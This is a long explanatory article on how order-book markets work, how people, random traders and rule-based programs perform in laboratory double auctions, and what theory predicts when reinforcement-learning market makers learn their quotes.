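# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to trade and make markets in order books

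## How an order book works and how agents learn to use one

A double auction is a market where buyers post the prices they will pay, called bids, and sellers post the prices they will accept, called asks. In a continuous double auction, anyone may post at any time, and a trade executes as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask. The unmatched bids and asks make up the order book. *Limit order books*, a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use order books.

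Researchers have placed programs with no knowledge of trading in order-book markets, where each learns by trial and error to increase its own profit. Experiments are needed to find out whether these programs trade at all, what prices they reach, and who ends up with the money. To follow the experiments, the reader needs to know how an order book works, how to score a market, and roughly how the programs learn.

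### Posting, crossing and cancelling

Gould and colleagues give an example of a small order book in which the highest bid is $1.50 and the lowest ask is $1.53. The 3-cent gap is the spread, and the average of the two prices, $1.515, is the mid-price. No trade happens yet because the most any buyer offers is less than the least any seller will accept.

Suppose a buyer now posts a bid at $1.48. It rests in the book behind the higher bids, and the spread and mid-price don't change. A bid at $1.51 would also rest in the book, but it would become the highest bid, narrowing the spread to 2 cents and raising the mid-price to $1.52. The buyer could cancel it at any time before someone trades against it, and the highest bid would then fall back to $1.50.

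A trader who wants to trade immediately has to cross the spread. Suppose the $1.51 bid has been cancelled and a seller sends an order for four units at $1.47 or better. The first two units sell to the buyers waiting at $1.50. Once those bids are used up, the price gets worse for the seller, and the third unit sells at $1.49 and the fourth at $1.48. All four sell above the seller's $1.47 limit because a trade executes at the price of the order already resting in the book. Afterwards the highest bid is $1.48 and the spread is 5 cents.

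Orders can also fill in part. Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010), in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, use a snapshot of the book for Microsoft shares to imagine an order to buy 2,000 of them at up to $24.08. Only 1,700 are on offer at that price or below. The buyer gets those, and the order for the other 300 stays in the book as the new highest bid. When several orders wait at the same price, most exchanges fill the oldest first, which gives traders a reason to post early.

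An agent that posts a limit order and waits may get a better price than if it crosses the spread and trades immediately at the price on offer, but it may not trade at all. Much of what a learning agent has to learn is when to post and when to cross.

### A market with a known answer

To judge whether a price is good, an experimenter has to know what every trader would have accepted, which nobody knows in a real market. In laboratory markets, experimenters solve this by assigning each trader a reservation price, which is the most a buyer can pay or the least a seller can accept. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, gave each trader a card showing only their own reservation price for one unit of a fictitious good. Smith's first market had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, with reservation prices on both sides running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents.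 Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, rebuilt this market as a computerised order book for language models. In their version, each trader can make one trade per round, and the exchange rejects any order that does not improve on the best standing order.

Theory predicts the price at which the number of buyers willing to pay it equals the number of sellers willing to accept it. At $1.50 there are eight buyers and four sellers, so some buyers go without and have a reason to bid more. At $2.50 there are four buyers and eight sellers. The numbers are equal only at $2.00, with six buyers and six sellers, and that price and quantity are the competitive equilibrium. No trader could calculate it from a single card, though Smith's human traders came close to it within a few rounds.

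A trade between a buyer with reservation price v and a seller with reservation price c creates a gain of v − c, whatever price p they agree on. The price only divides the gain: v − p for the buyer, p − c for the seller. Pairing the six highest buyers with the six lowest sellers gives

2.50 + 2.00 + 1.50 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 0.00 = $7.50,

and no other set of trades gives more. A seventh trade would bring in a buyer at $1.75 and a seller at $2.25 and lose 50 cents. The sixth, between two traders who both hold $2.00 cards, adds nothing, so five well-chosen trades already capture the whole $7.50.

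Allocative efficiency is the gain that traders actually realise as a share of this maximum. Here is a round that goes less well:

| Buyer's reservation price | Seller's reservation price | Trade price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.25 | $1.75 | $2.40 | $0.85 | $0.65 |
| $2.50 | $0.75 | $1.60 | $0.90 | $0.85 |
| $3.00 | $2.25 | $2.60 | $0.40 | $0.35 |
| $2.25 | $1.00 | $1.80 | $0.45 | $0.80 |
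| Total | | | $2.60 | $2.65 |

The traders gain $5.25 out of a possible $7.50, an efficiency of 70 percent. They lose $1.00 because the seller at $2.25 sold a unit that the seller at $1.25, who sold nothing, could have supplied for less. They lose the other $1.25 because the buyer at $2.75 and the seller at $1.50 never traded.

Smith also measured price dispersion, or alpha, which is the standard deviation of trade prices around the predicted equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price. The four prices in the table differ from $2.00 by $0.40, $0.40, $0.60 and $0.20. The average squared difference is 0.18, and its square root is about $0.42, so alpha is about 21 percent.

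It takes several of these numbers to describe a market. If a round has only one trade, at $2.00 between the buyer willing to pay the most and the seller willing to accept the least, alpha is zero but efficiency is only 33 percent. Smith pointed out that every buyer could also trade with the seller whose card shows the same price, from the pair at $3.25 down to the pair at $0.75. The average price of those eleven trades would be exactly $2.00, but no buyer or seller would make a gain.

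### Market makers

In Smith's market, buyers want the good and sellers have it, but many real markets also include traders who want neither to keep the good nor to get rid of it, such as market makers. The SEC's *Market Maker* page defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at publicly quoted prices. Suppose a market maker bids $1.95 and asks $2.05. Whenever a seller accepts the bid and a buyer accepts the ask, the market maker keeps 10 cents.

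Customers do not arrive in such neat pairs, which exposes the market maker to inventory risk. If ten sellers in a row take the bid, the market maker holds ten units that cost $1.95 each. If the highest bid elsewhere then drops to $1.80, selling all ten loses $1.50, the profit on fifteen completed pairs.

Adverse selection is the risk that a customer knows more than the market maker about what a good is worth. Usually a buyer who pays $2.05 gets something worth $2.00, and the market maker earns 5 cents. But if the buyer has learned that the good is really worth $2.30, the market maker loses 25 cents. One such customer in six wipes out the earnings from the other five. The obvious defence is a wider spread, and there is a good deal of theory about how wide it must be.

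### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding out, by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. A learning agent could, for example, play the buyer whose card reads $2.50. At each turn the agent observes its reservation price, the highest bid, the lowest ask and perhaps some recent trades. It then chooses an action, such as bidding $1.80, bidding high enough to cross, or doing nothing. If it buys at price p, its reward is 2.50 − p. The agent isn't told what a bid is for and has to learn from these rewards. The rule that turns its observations into actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

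One standard method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected.

An agent can only reinforce actions it has tried, so it has to explore. The simplest method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is one in ten and there are ten possible actions, the agent takes a particular action it does not currently favour once in a hundred turns on average, and a particular sequence of five such actions once in ten billion tries. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a serious obstacle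 to trade, because two agents must both take the right steps before either benefits from an exchange, and by then they may have settled on another way to earn reward.

An order book makes this easier. A bid that one agent posts at random stays in the book until another agent posts a matching ask, so the two agents don't have to experiment at the same time or in the same place.

### Several learners at once

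Suppose the buyer with the $3.25 card discovers that sellers accept $1.50. It bids that every round and earns $1.75 each time. But the sellers are learning too, and once they find that refused buyers come back with higher bids, they hold out for $2.20. The buyer still bids $1.50 but now earns nothing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this problem, called non-stationarity, as the basic difference between learning alone and learning alongside other agents. An agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the rules of the environment both stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies. Convergence guarantees for a single learner therefore no longer hold.

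A small game shows how learning can fail to converge. A market maker quotes in one of two order books, and a fast trader looks for outdated quotes in one of them. If they pick the same book, the fast trader wins a dollar from the market maker; otherwise, the market maker wins a dollar from the fast trader. Let a be the probability that the fast trader picks the first book and b the probability that the market maker does. The fast trader's expected reward is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), and the market maker's is the negative of that. When each keeps adjusting its own probability in the direction that raises its expected reward, a rises as long as b is above one half, and b falls as long as a is above one half. The two probabilities circle the point where both are one half without reaching it. More generally, according to Murphy, when two agents have two actions each, gradient learning in very small steps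 may not converge, but if it does, it ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents may never converge if they ignore the fact that other agents are also learning, but that they can still perform acceptably in practice. Whether a population of learning traders will do so therefore has to be tested by experiment.

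How easily agents discover trade depends on the training method. In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment and learns only from its own experience. With parameter sharing, all agents use one network trained on everyone's experience, but they still act differently because each feeds in its own observations. Sharing makes trade far easier to discover. Johanson and colleagues explain why using the AI Economist, an earlier simulated economy whose agents shared parameters. Once two copies of the network trade by chance, every other copy can start looking for trades on purpose. Independent agents must each make the discovery themselves, although it is easier for later ones because the early ones are already trading.

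*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) notes two drawbacks of sharing a policy: all agents must have the same set of actions, and the joint result can fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The second problem arises when agents that see the same thing should act differently. If ten identical traders must split into five particular buyers and five particular sellers, the best shared policy has each trader choose by a fair coin toss, which produces the right split once in 1,024 rounds on average. The label "independent" can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean that agents have separate networks. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) trains its "independent" algorithms with one shared network.

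### What counts as success

Johanson and colleagues list possible outcomes of training a population of traders. The agents could learn nothing useful, learn to provide for themselves and never trade, trade at prices that ignore the conditions around them, or behave roughly as supply and demand predict. So for any experiment, it is worth asking whether trade appears, whether prices track scarcity, how much of the possible gain the traders realise, and who gets it.

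Researchers can tell whether trade appears by counting trades, at least where agents have some other way to earn reward. To test whether scarcity sets the price, they need a second experiment, in which they remove the two cheapest sellers from Smith's market and train a new population. Supply and demand now meet at $2.25, with five trades. If the new agents still trade around $2.00, something other than scarcity is setting their price.

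Efficiency doesn't measure how the gains are divided between buyers and sellers, so that needs a separate measure. In the full market, if the five highest-value buyers trade with the five lowest-cost sellers at $2.25 per trade, efficiency is 100 percent, but the sellers gain $5.00 in total and the buyers $2.50. At a price of $2.00, each side would have gained $3.75.

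## Human, random and simple rule-based traders in laboratory auctions

Economists have tested people, programs that post random prices, and programs that follow a few simple rules in the same kind of auction. Their results are the benchmarks for agents that learn, because a high score means little without other traders' scores in the same market for comparison.

### Smith's classroom markets

Smith's traders were mostly second- and third-year university students. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a bid or an ask, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two who traded then sat out the rest of the round. A round lasted five to ten minutes, after which everyone started again with the same card, so the students could use what they had learned about prices. In the market with eleven buyers and eleven sellers, where theory predicts six trades at $2.00, they did as follows:

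| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (percent) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Every price was between $1.70 and $2.25, although the cards allowed anything from $0.75 to $3.25. Alpha rose slightly in the fourth round, the only round in which a buyer and a seller traded even though their cards should have priced them out of the market.

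Prices approached the equilibrium in eight of Smith's ten markets. In one of the exceptions, every seller had a card setting a minimum price of $3.10, which was also the predicted price, so trading at the predicted price would earn the sellers no profit. The price settled about 20 cents higher and stayed there when Smith gave the buyers new cards that reduced demand. Smith then ran the same market with cash payments, including 5 cents just for making a trade, and by the third round every trade was at $3.10. A learning agent rewarded only with its profit is like the unpaid sellers, because it gains no more from trading at its reservation price than from doing nothing.

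In the other exception, only sellers could call out prices. In the first round, five buyers paid $2.69 or more, when the equilibrium was $2.25. They then saw others pay as little as $2.00 and refused high asks from then on. The average price was below the equilibrium, to the buyers' advantage, in each of the next three rounds. When Smith let buyers quote as well, prices moved back toward the equilibrium.

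Smith also changed the cards partway through some experiments. A class of graduate students had alpha below 1 percent when he handed out new buyer cards that raised the equilibrium price to $3.45. Prices overshot to an average of $3.68 in the next round, then fell to $3.52, so even good traders needed a round or two to find a new price.

### Traders that quote at random

To test how much of this depends on the students' intelligence, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the students with two kinds of program that post random prices. An unconstrained trader draws any price between zero and a fixed ceiling, with all prices equally likely. A constrained trader draws only prices that cannot cause it a loss, so a buyer draws between zero and its reservation price, and a seller between its reservation price and the ceiling. Neither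 kind has any memory or tries to make a profit.

De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011), in *Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, review Gode and Sunder's tests of unconstrained random traders, constrained random traders and human traders in five markets. The unconstrained traders' prices were random noise. The constrained traders' efficiency was close to 100 percent, about the same as the humans', and their prices moved toward the equilibrium within each round.

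Smith's market shows why the constraint matters so much. Without it, traders will buy and sell at a loss, so given enough time all eleven buyers and all eleven sellers end up trading. The buyers' cards and the sellers' cards each add up to $22.00, so the total gain is zero no matter who trades with whom.

The constraint rules out losses, but a constrained buyer could still trade with a seller whose card shows the same amount, and neither would gain. The order book makes that very unlikely. A constrained buyer with a $3.25 card bids above $2.00 in 38 percent of its attempts, a buyer with a $2.25 card in 11 percent, and a buyer with a $1.75 card never. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to hold the highest bid, and the sellers with the lowest costs likewise tend to hold the lowest ask. These traders usually trade first and leave. The remaining traders can agree only on prices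 in a narrower range around $2.00, so late trades are closer to the equilibrium than early ones.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. That seems right for the markets they tested, but the name "zero intelligence" is slightly misleading because the constrained traders sensibly refuse every losing trade, which accounts for most of their improvement over the unconstrained traders.

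Random traders also differ from people in profit dispersion and in how their prices change from round to round. Gode and Sunder used profit dispersion to measure how far each trader's profit was from what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. Human and random traders had similar efficiency but different profit dispersion. Smith's students had a lower alpha in the fifth round than in the first because they remembered earlier prices. Constrained random traders carry no information from one round to the next, so any narrowing of their prices within a round is lost when the next one begins.

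### When random traders get the price wrong

Dave Cliff, a computer scientist, argued that the random traders found the equilibrium price only because of the supply and demand that Gode and Sunder gave them. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1998) report that the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that a probability calculation predicts the size of the error.

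Smith's market happens to be symmetric around the equilibrium price of $2.00. If the price ceiling is $4.00, the buyer with a $3.25 card draws quotes from $0 to $3.25, and the seller with a $0.75 card draws from $0.75 to $4.00. These ranges are mirror images around $2.00, and every other buyer has a mirror-image seller. As long as the next quote is equally likely to come from either side, the average price must be $2.00.

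In a market with five buyers who would each pay up to $3.00 and ten sellers who would each accept $1.00, only five sellers can trade. The others should undercut them until the price reaches $1.00, the competitive equilibrium. But random buyers draw bids between $0 and $3.00, and random sellers draw asks between $1.00 and $4.00. These ranges are again symmetric around $2.00. If each trade clears the book and the next quote is equally likely to come from either side, the average price is $2.00, twice the equilibrium.

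With ten buyers and five sellers instead, competition among the buyers should push the price up to $3.00. The random traders draw from the same two ranges regardless of how many buyers and sellers there are, so their average price is still $2.00.

Random traders in this example miss the equilibrium price but still achieve full allocative efficiency. Each trade creates a gain of $2.00 at any price, and five trades take place, so the traders realise the whole $10.00. The price affects only how buyers and sellers divide that gain. With ten sellers, the buyers would receive all $10.00 at the equilibrium price, but they receive only about $5.00 at random prices. The example is therefore an exception to De Luca and colleagues' claim that random traders who miss the equilibrium price will also score badly on allocative efficiency.

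According to De Luca and colleagues, random traders fail to reach the equilibrium when the supply curve is much steeper or flatter than the demand curve, or when both are flat and one side has more traders, as in the example above. Markets like these were already familiar to experimental economists, who had used them since Smith's 1962 paper.

### A trader that adjusts its margin

Cliff then looked for the least intelligence that would fix the problem. The result was the Zero-Intelligence-Plus trader, or ZIP, which Cliff introduced in 1997. A ZIP trader has a reservation price λ and a profit margin μ, and Cliff (2006), in *ZIP60*, gives the price it quotes as

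p = λ(1 + μ) for a seller, and p = λ(1 − μ) for a buyer.

A seller with a reservation price of $1.50 and a margin of 20 percent asks $1.80. After each quote in the market, the trader decides whether to change its margin. A seller raises its margin if a trade has just occurred at or above its price, since it could have asked for more. If it still has a unit to sell, it lowers its margin when its price is above a bid that another seller accepts, or at or above a rival's ask that no buyer accepts. Buyers follow the same rules in reverse.

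The size of the change comes from the Widrow-Hoff rule, a standard method in machine learning for moving a number part of the way toward a target. The target τ is the latest quoted price plus or minus a small random amount. The trader computes

Δ = β(τ − p),

Γ_new = γΓ_old + (1 − γ)Δ,

p_new = p + Γ_new,

and then works out the margin that gives the new price. Here β is the learning rate, and γ, the momentum, makes the trader continue partly in the direction of its previous change Γ_old, which smooths out noise. Suppose the seller asking $1.80 sees a trade at $2.10, with β = 0.3, no momentum and a target of exactly $2.10. It moves 30 percent of the way, to $1.89, and its margin rises to 26 percent.

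In the market with ten sellers and five buyers, some sellers always have a unit left. Under this rule, they keep cutting their margins while they fail to sell, which random traders do not do. Cliff found that ZIP traders reached the equilibrium in the kinds of market where random traders had failed, and that they adapted when supply or demand suddenly changed.

Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut published another simple trader, GD, in 1998. A GD trader uses recent quotes and trades to estimate the probability that someone will accept each possible price, and then quotes the price with the highest expected profit. A buyer with a $2.50 card might estimate that a bid of $1.80 has a 40 percent chance of being accepted, a bid of $2.00 has 70 percent and a bid of $2.20 has 90 percent. The expected profits are 28, 35 and 27 cents, so it bids $2.00.

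Some successful programs do even less. Kaplan's Sniper won a trading contest at the Santa Fe Institute with $10,000 in prize money. It waits for other traders to narrow the spread, then takes the best price available. It also acts if an ask falls below the lowest price of the previous round, or if time is running out. De Luca and colleagues point out that the Sniper depends on others to discover the price. If every trader is a Sniper, they all wait until just before the close, then trade in a rush at prices that show no sign of equilibrium.

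### People against programs

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reported the first experiments to put people and trading programs, previously tested separately, in the same market. In each of the six experiments, run at IBM, half of the traders were people at computer terminals and half were programs that all used the same strategy. That strategy was ZIP in two experiments and MGD, a modified version of GD, in the other four.

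The IBM team slowed the programs down to give the people a chance to trade with them. Fast programs slept for about one second between actions, but woke early whenever anyone quoted or traded. Slow programs slept for about five seconds and woke early only for trades. All the experiments used fast programs except one of the two with ZIP.

The programs earned more than the people in all six experiments. De Luca and colleagues calculate an average surplus of 10,381 for the programs and 7,358 for the people, a difference of 41 percent. These totals also depend on the reservation prices each group received, so a fairer comparison divides each group's profit by what it would have earned if every trade had been at the equilibrium price. On this measure, which the IBM team also called efficiency, the programs scored 102.6 percent and the people 87.6 percent, so the programs scored about 17 percent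 higher. Unlike allocative efficiency, this measure can exceed 100 percent, because a group can gain from prices that are bad for the other group.

Das and colleagues had not expected this, because all-human and all-program markets had both come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. They also found that prices in the mixed markets stayed far from equilibrium, although they converge well when all the traders are of one type. A benchmark from a market with one type of trader may therefore be of little use for judging a mixed one.

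The programs' advantage over people may come more from speed than from good judgement. De Luca and colleagues ran new experiments with fewer artificial restrictions and concluded that speed mainly explained the earlier advantage, though the experimental design may also have contributed. *Why Robots Failed* reports that people can outperform programs that handle one order at a time in some circumstances, but never programs that handle several at once.

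People may also trade differently when they know that programs are present. De Luca and colleagues describe 18 sessions run by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt, six for each of three conditions. Adding programs to a market of people reduced efficiency when the people weren't told about them, but markets were more efficient when the people knew. Grossklags and Schmidt warned that results varied a lot between sessions, and advised caution about experiments that run each condition only once. That caution applies to the IBM study, which had only one session with slow programs.

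### Rankings that did not last

Researchers also ran the programs against each other to find the best one. IBM's usual test split the buyers and sellers evenly between two strategies and matched each trader with one that had the same reservation prices but used the other strategy. MGD won these tests, and in 2002 IBM reported that MGD's successor, GDX, was better. Perukrishnen Vytelingum introduced Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) in his 2006 doctoral thesis. De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, found that AA beat the earlier programs and did better against people than those programs had.

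AA's reputation rested for years on fewer than 30,000 simulated markets. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, returned to the original test conditions and simulated more than a million markets, covering every possible mix of the competing strategies. GDX regularly outperformed AA. Whether AA won depended on how many of the other traders also used it, and the original tests had covered too few mixes to show this.

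Cliff had already run 3.4 million simulations with a different set of competitors, in which AA lost overall to both ZIP and a program called Shaver. Shaver doesn't learn, and only improves on the best price in the book by the smallest step allowed, unless that would make a loss. A learning agent that beats one set of opponents could likewise lose to a simple rule that its designers never tested it against.

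### What a learning agent has to beat

ZIP has a good deal of trading knowledge built in, since its rules specify when to raise a margin and when to lower it. The traders in Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion's *Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market* (2001) had to learn from profit alone. They used a method from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. Each trader gives every possible price a score and chooses each price with probability proportional to its score. After a trade, it adds the profit to the score of the price it used. If a seller's scores are 1 for $1.50 and 3 for $2.00, it asks $1.50 a quarter of the time. If it then earns $1.00 at that price, the scores become 2 and 3, and it asks $1.50 two-fifths of the time. The full method also reduces old scores over time and keeps traders experimenting.

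These traders bought and sold electricity in a simulated double auction that collected all bids and asks before matching them. Whatever learning parameters the researchers chose, efficiency was generally high, and the structure of the market largely determined whether buyers or sellers had the advantage. These results are good evidence about the auction but weak evidence about learning, because if slow and fast learners all produce efficient markets, the efficiency may come mostly from the auction's rules, as it did with Gode and Sunder's random traders.

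If a neural network learned only to avoid losing trades over a million rounds, and otherwise quoted at random, it would have changed from an unconstrained random trader into a constrained one. In Smith's market, its efficiency would rise from zero to nearly 100 percent. A researcher who looked only at efficiency might conclude that the network had learned to trade well. If the exchange rejected losing orders, the network could score nearly as high before any training.

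A study that reports high efficiency therefore needs a baseline of constrained random traders with the same reservation prices, under the same rules. It should also include a market where random traders miss the competitive price. If ten sellers have reservation prices of $1.00 and five buyers have reservation prices of $3.00, both random and skilled traders can reach 100 percent efficiency, but only traders that respond to competition will bring the price down from $2.00 toward $1.00.

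## What theory predicts when market makers learn

Competition among ordinary sellers pushes prices down toward their costs. Market makers compete too, but when they post a quote they don't know what a trade will cost them, because that depends on who accepts it. Economists worked out decades ago what a market maker should quote if it knows the odds it faces. More recently, computer scientists have studied what happens when market makers must learn those odds from experience. In one of their models, the learners approach competitive quotes. In another, they push the price ever further above the asset's fundamental value.

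### Why a competitive market maker needs a spread

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that a market maker needs a spread even if it has no costs, doesn't mind risk and expects no profit, because of adverse selection. The market maker loses money to insiders, who know what the asset is worth, and has to recover it from customers who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

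If V is the good's true value, the quotes that break even are

ask = E[V | the next customer buys], bid = E[V | the next customer sells],

where E[V | …] is the average of V in the cases where the statement after the bar is true. At a higher ask, a rival could charge slightly less, take all the buyers and still make a profit. At a lower ask, the market maker would lose money on average.

Glosten and Milgrom's example is a stock worth either $1 or $11. Suppose the two values are equally likely, so the average is $6, and one customer in five is an insider. Insiders buy if the stock is worth $11 and sell if it is worth $1, while the others buy or sell with equal probability at any price. Of every 100 customers, on average 10 are insiders who buy and 40 are other buyers. At an ask of A, the market maker loses 11 − A to each of the 10 and gains an average of A − 6 from each of the 40. It breaks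 even when

10(11 − A) = 40(A − 6),

which gives an ask of $7. The same calculation for sellers gives a bid of $5. If only one customer in ten is an insider, the quotes are $6.50 and $5.50. With equal odds, the spread is always the share of insiders times the gap between the two values.

When a customer buys at $7, the market maker's estimate of the stock's value rises to exactly $7, and its next quotes are about $6.00 and $7.92. Trading therefore gradually reveals what the insiders know, and the spread eventually shrinks. According to Glosten and Milgrom, raising the share of insiders from 10 to 20 percent roughly doubles the spread at first, but prices absorb nearly all the inside information in about a quarter of the time. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) reports that, in a simulated market, informed orders hurt market makers most when the market as a whole was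 poorly informed. As the market became better informed, market makers' profits tended to rise, because the benefit of more accurate prices outweighed the losses to informed traders.

A market can also close altogether if uninformed customers refuse bad prices. Suppose the chance of the high value is only one in five, so the stock is worth $3 on average, and 30 percent of customers are insiders. Half of the uninformed customers would buy at $3, and that share falls steadily to zero at $6. The market maker earns the most from them at an ask of $4.50, but per arriving customer it gains only about 26 cents from them and loses 39 cents to insiders. No ask below $11 breaks even, so nobody can buy. Glosten and Milgrom note that a market that has closed completely stays closed until the inside information gets out some other way, because there are no trades to reveal it. They suggest that everyone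 could be better off if the market maker had some monopoly power and could cover losses on some trades with profits on others. The competitive spread is therefore a useful benchmark, but it isn't always best for customers.

### Adjusting for inventory

Glosten and Milgrom's market maker is indifferent to how much stock it holds. *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) studies a market maker that is averse to the risk of holding stock, but whose customers know no more than it does. Suppose it holds q units from the current time t until a closing time T, while the mid-price s moves at random with volatility σ. The variance of its holding's value is then q²σ²(T − t), and the market maker treats γ/2 times this variance as a cost, where γ is its risk aversion.

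Take their parameters of s = $100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1 and T = 1, and suppose the market maker holds three units at the start. The risk costs it $1.80. A fourth unit would raise that to $3.20, so it would pay at most $98.60 for one. Selling a unit would lower the cost to $0.80, so it would accept $99.00. It centres its quotes on the average of these two prices, $98.80, which is what the general formula gives:

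r = s − qγσ²(T − t) = 100 − 3 × 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 98.80.

Around this price it quotes a spread of approximately

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k),

where k measures how quickly orders dry up as a quote moves away from the mid-price. With k = 1.5 the spread is $1.69, so the market maker bids $97.95 and asks $99.65. With no inventory it would quote $99.15 and $100.85. The lower quotes attract buyers and put off sellers, which brings the inventory back toward zero.

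Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations at each of three levels of risk aversion. They compared these quotes with symmetric quotes, which have the same average spread but stay centred on the mid-price:

| Risk aversion γ | Average spread | Profit with adjusted quotes (standard deviation) | Profit with symmetric quotes (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.35 | 68.6 (8.7) | 68.8 (12.8) |
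| 0.1 | $1.49 | 65.0 (6.6) | 68.4 (12.7) |
| 1 | $3.02 | 31.4 (5.0) | 44.0 (11.0) |

At γ = 0.1, adjusting for inventory costs 5 percent of the profit and cuts its standard deviation almost in half.

This spread is wider than a competitive spread. As γ approaches zero, it approaches 2/k, or $1.33, even though the market maker no longer minds risk and faces no insiders. The market maker charges that much because the larger margin makes up for having fewer customers. Its rivals don't react to its quotes, so none of them undercuts it.

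### Several market makers and one informed trader

Both sets of formulas depend on numbers that a learning agent doesn't have, such as the share of insiders or the volatility. Theorists often judge learners by their regret, which is how much more they would have earned, in hindsight, from the best alternative. *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book* (2026) studies a single learning market maker. Earlier work had found that regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), even when market prices and customers' valuations come from a fixed distribution. A learner that can see the order book can limit this growth to about √T, even if market prices follow no fixed pattern. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be 1,000 instead of 10,000. But a bound on one learner's regret doesn't determine the prices several market makers reach when they learn against each other.

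*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) studies two or more market makers who post quotes for a good whose value V is between $0 and $1. Each round, a new V is drawn from the same distribution, which the market makers don't know. A trader who knows V then has to trade, buying at the lowest ask if V is above the mid-price m and selling at the highest bid if V is below m. Market makers with the same best price share the order.

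The trader can't refuse to trade, so it chooses the better of buying and selling, even if both lose money. If the quotes are $0.25 and $0.75 and V is $0.60, buying loses 15 cents and selling loses 35. This assumption is unusual, but Onger and Foscari have in mind markets such as commodities, where the amount traded hardly responds to price. The trader's forced losses let market makers recover what they lose when V is far from the mid-price, a role that uninformed customers play in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

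In equilibrium, competition again removes all expected profit:

a = E[V | V > m], b = E[V | V < m].

Each side has to break even separately, because a market maker could simply stop quoting on a side that lost money. The mid-price must also be the midpoint of the two quotes it leads to:

m = (E[V | V > m] + E[V | V < m]) / 2.

A value of m that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. If V is uniform on [0, 1], the average of the values above m is (1 + m)/2 and the average of the values below m is m/2. The midpoint of these two averages is (1 + 2m)/4, which equals m only at m = 0.5. The competitive bid is therefore $0.25 and the ask is $0.75.

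Nobody profits from a 50-cent spread on a good worth 50 cents on average, even though it looks like collusion. If two market makers both quoted $0.15 and $0.85 instead, they would earn 10 cents per round between them, or 5 cents each. Either could then quote $0.16 and $0.84, win every order and earn 9 cents.

Going below the competitive ask is unprofitable. Suppose one market maker asks $0.70 and stops bidding. The mid-price falls to $0.475, so the trader buys a little more often, and the units it buys are worth $0.7375 on average. The market maker loses almost 4 cents on each.

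With some other distributions, undercutting a zero-profit quote is profitable because it changes which values of V lead the trader to buy. Suppose V is within half a cent of $0.50 half of the time and uniform on [0, 1] otherwise. By symmetry, 0.5 is still a fixed point, with quotes of about $0.37 and $0.63. If one market maker cuts its ask to $0.605 and stops bidding, the mid-price falls to about $0.49. The trader now buys whenever V is close to $0.50, and the average unit sold is worth only $0.58, so the market maker earns about 2 cents on each sale. The quotes of $0.37 and $0.63 are therefore not an equilibrium, even though they make zero profit. This market has two equilibria, with mid-prices of about $0.38 and $0.62. Onger and Foscari prove that at least one equilibrium exists for any continuous distribution of V.

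### Which learners approach the competitive quotes

Onger and Foscari's learning result covers market makers with no internal regret. For such a market maker, the average gain from replacing one pair of quotes with any other, in every round where it played the first pair, must shrink to zero as play goes on. This is stricter than comparing its whole history with one fixed pair, because good results in some rounds can't make up for a poor pair of quotes in others.

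Two market makers of this kind couldn't keep quoting $0.15 and $0.85. In hindsight, each would have earned 9 cents per round instead of 5 by quoting $0.16 and $0.84, so its regret would stay at 4 cents per round or more. This comparison assumes the rival's quotes stay the same. An agent that expected its rival to retaliate might keep the wide spread, and its internal regret would then stay high.

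In the proof, market makers choose prices from a grid and see only their own profits. Over time, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no market maker would gain by replacing one bid-ask pair with another every time it quotes that pair. As the grid becomes finer, the best bid and ask in every correlated equilibrium approach the competitive bid and ask, or the range these span if there are several competitive equilibria.

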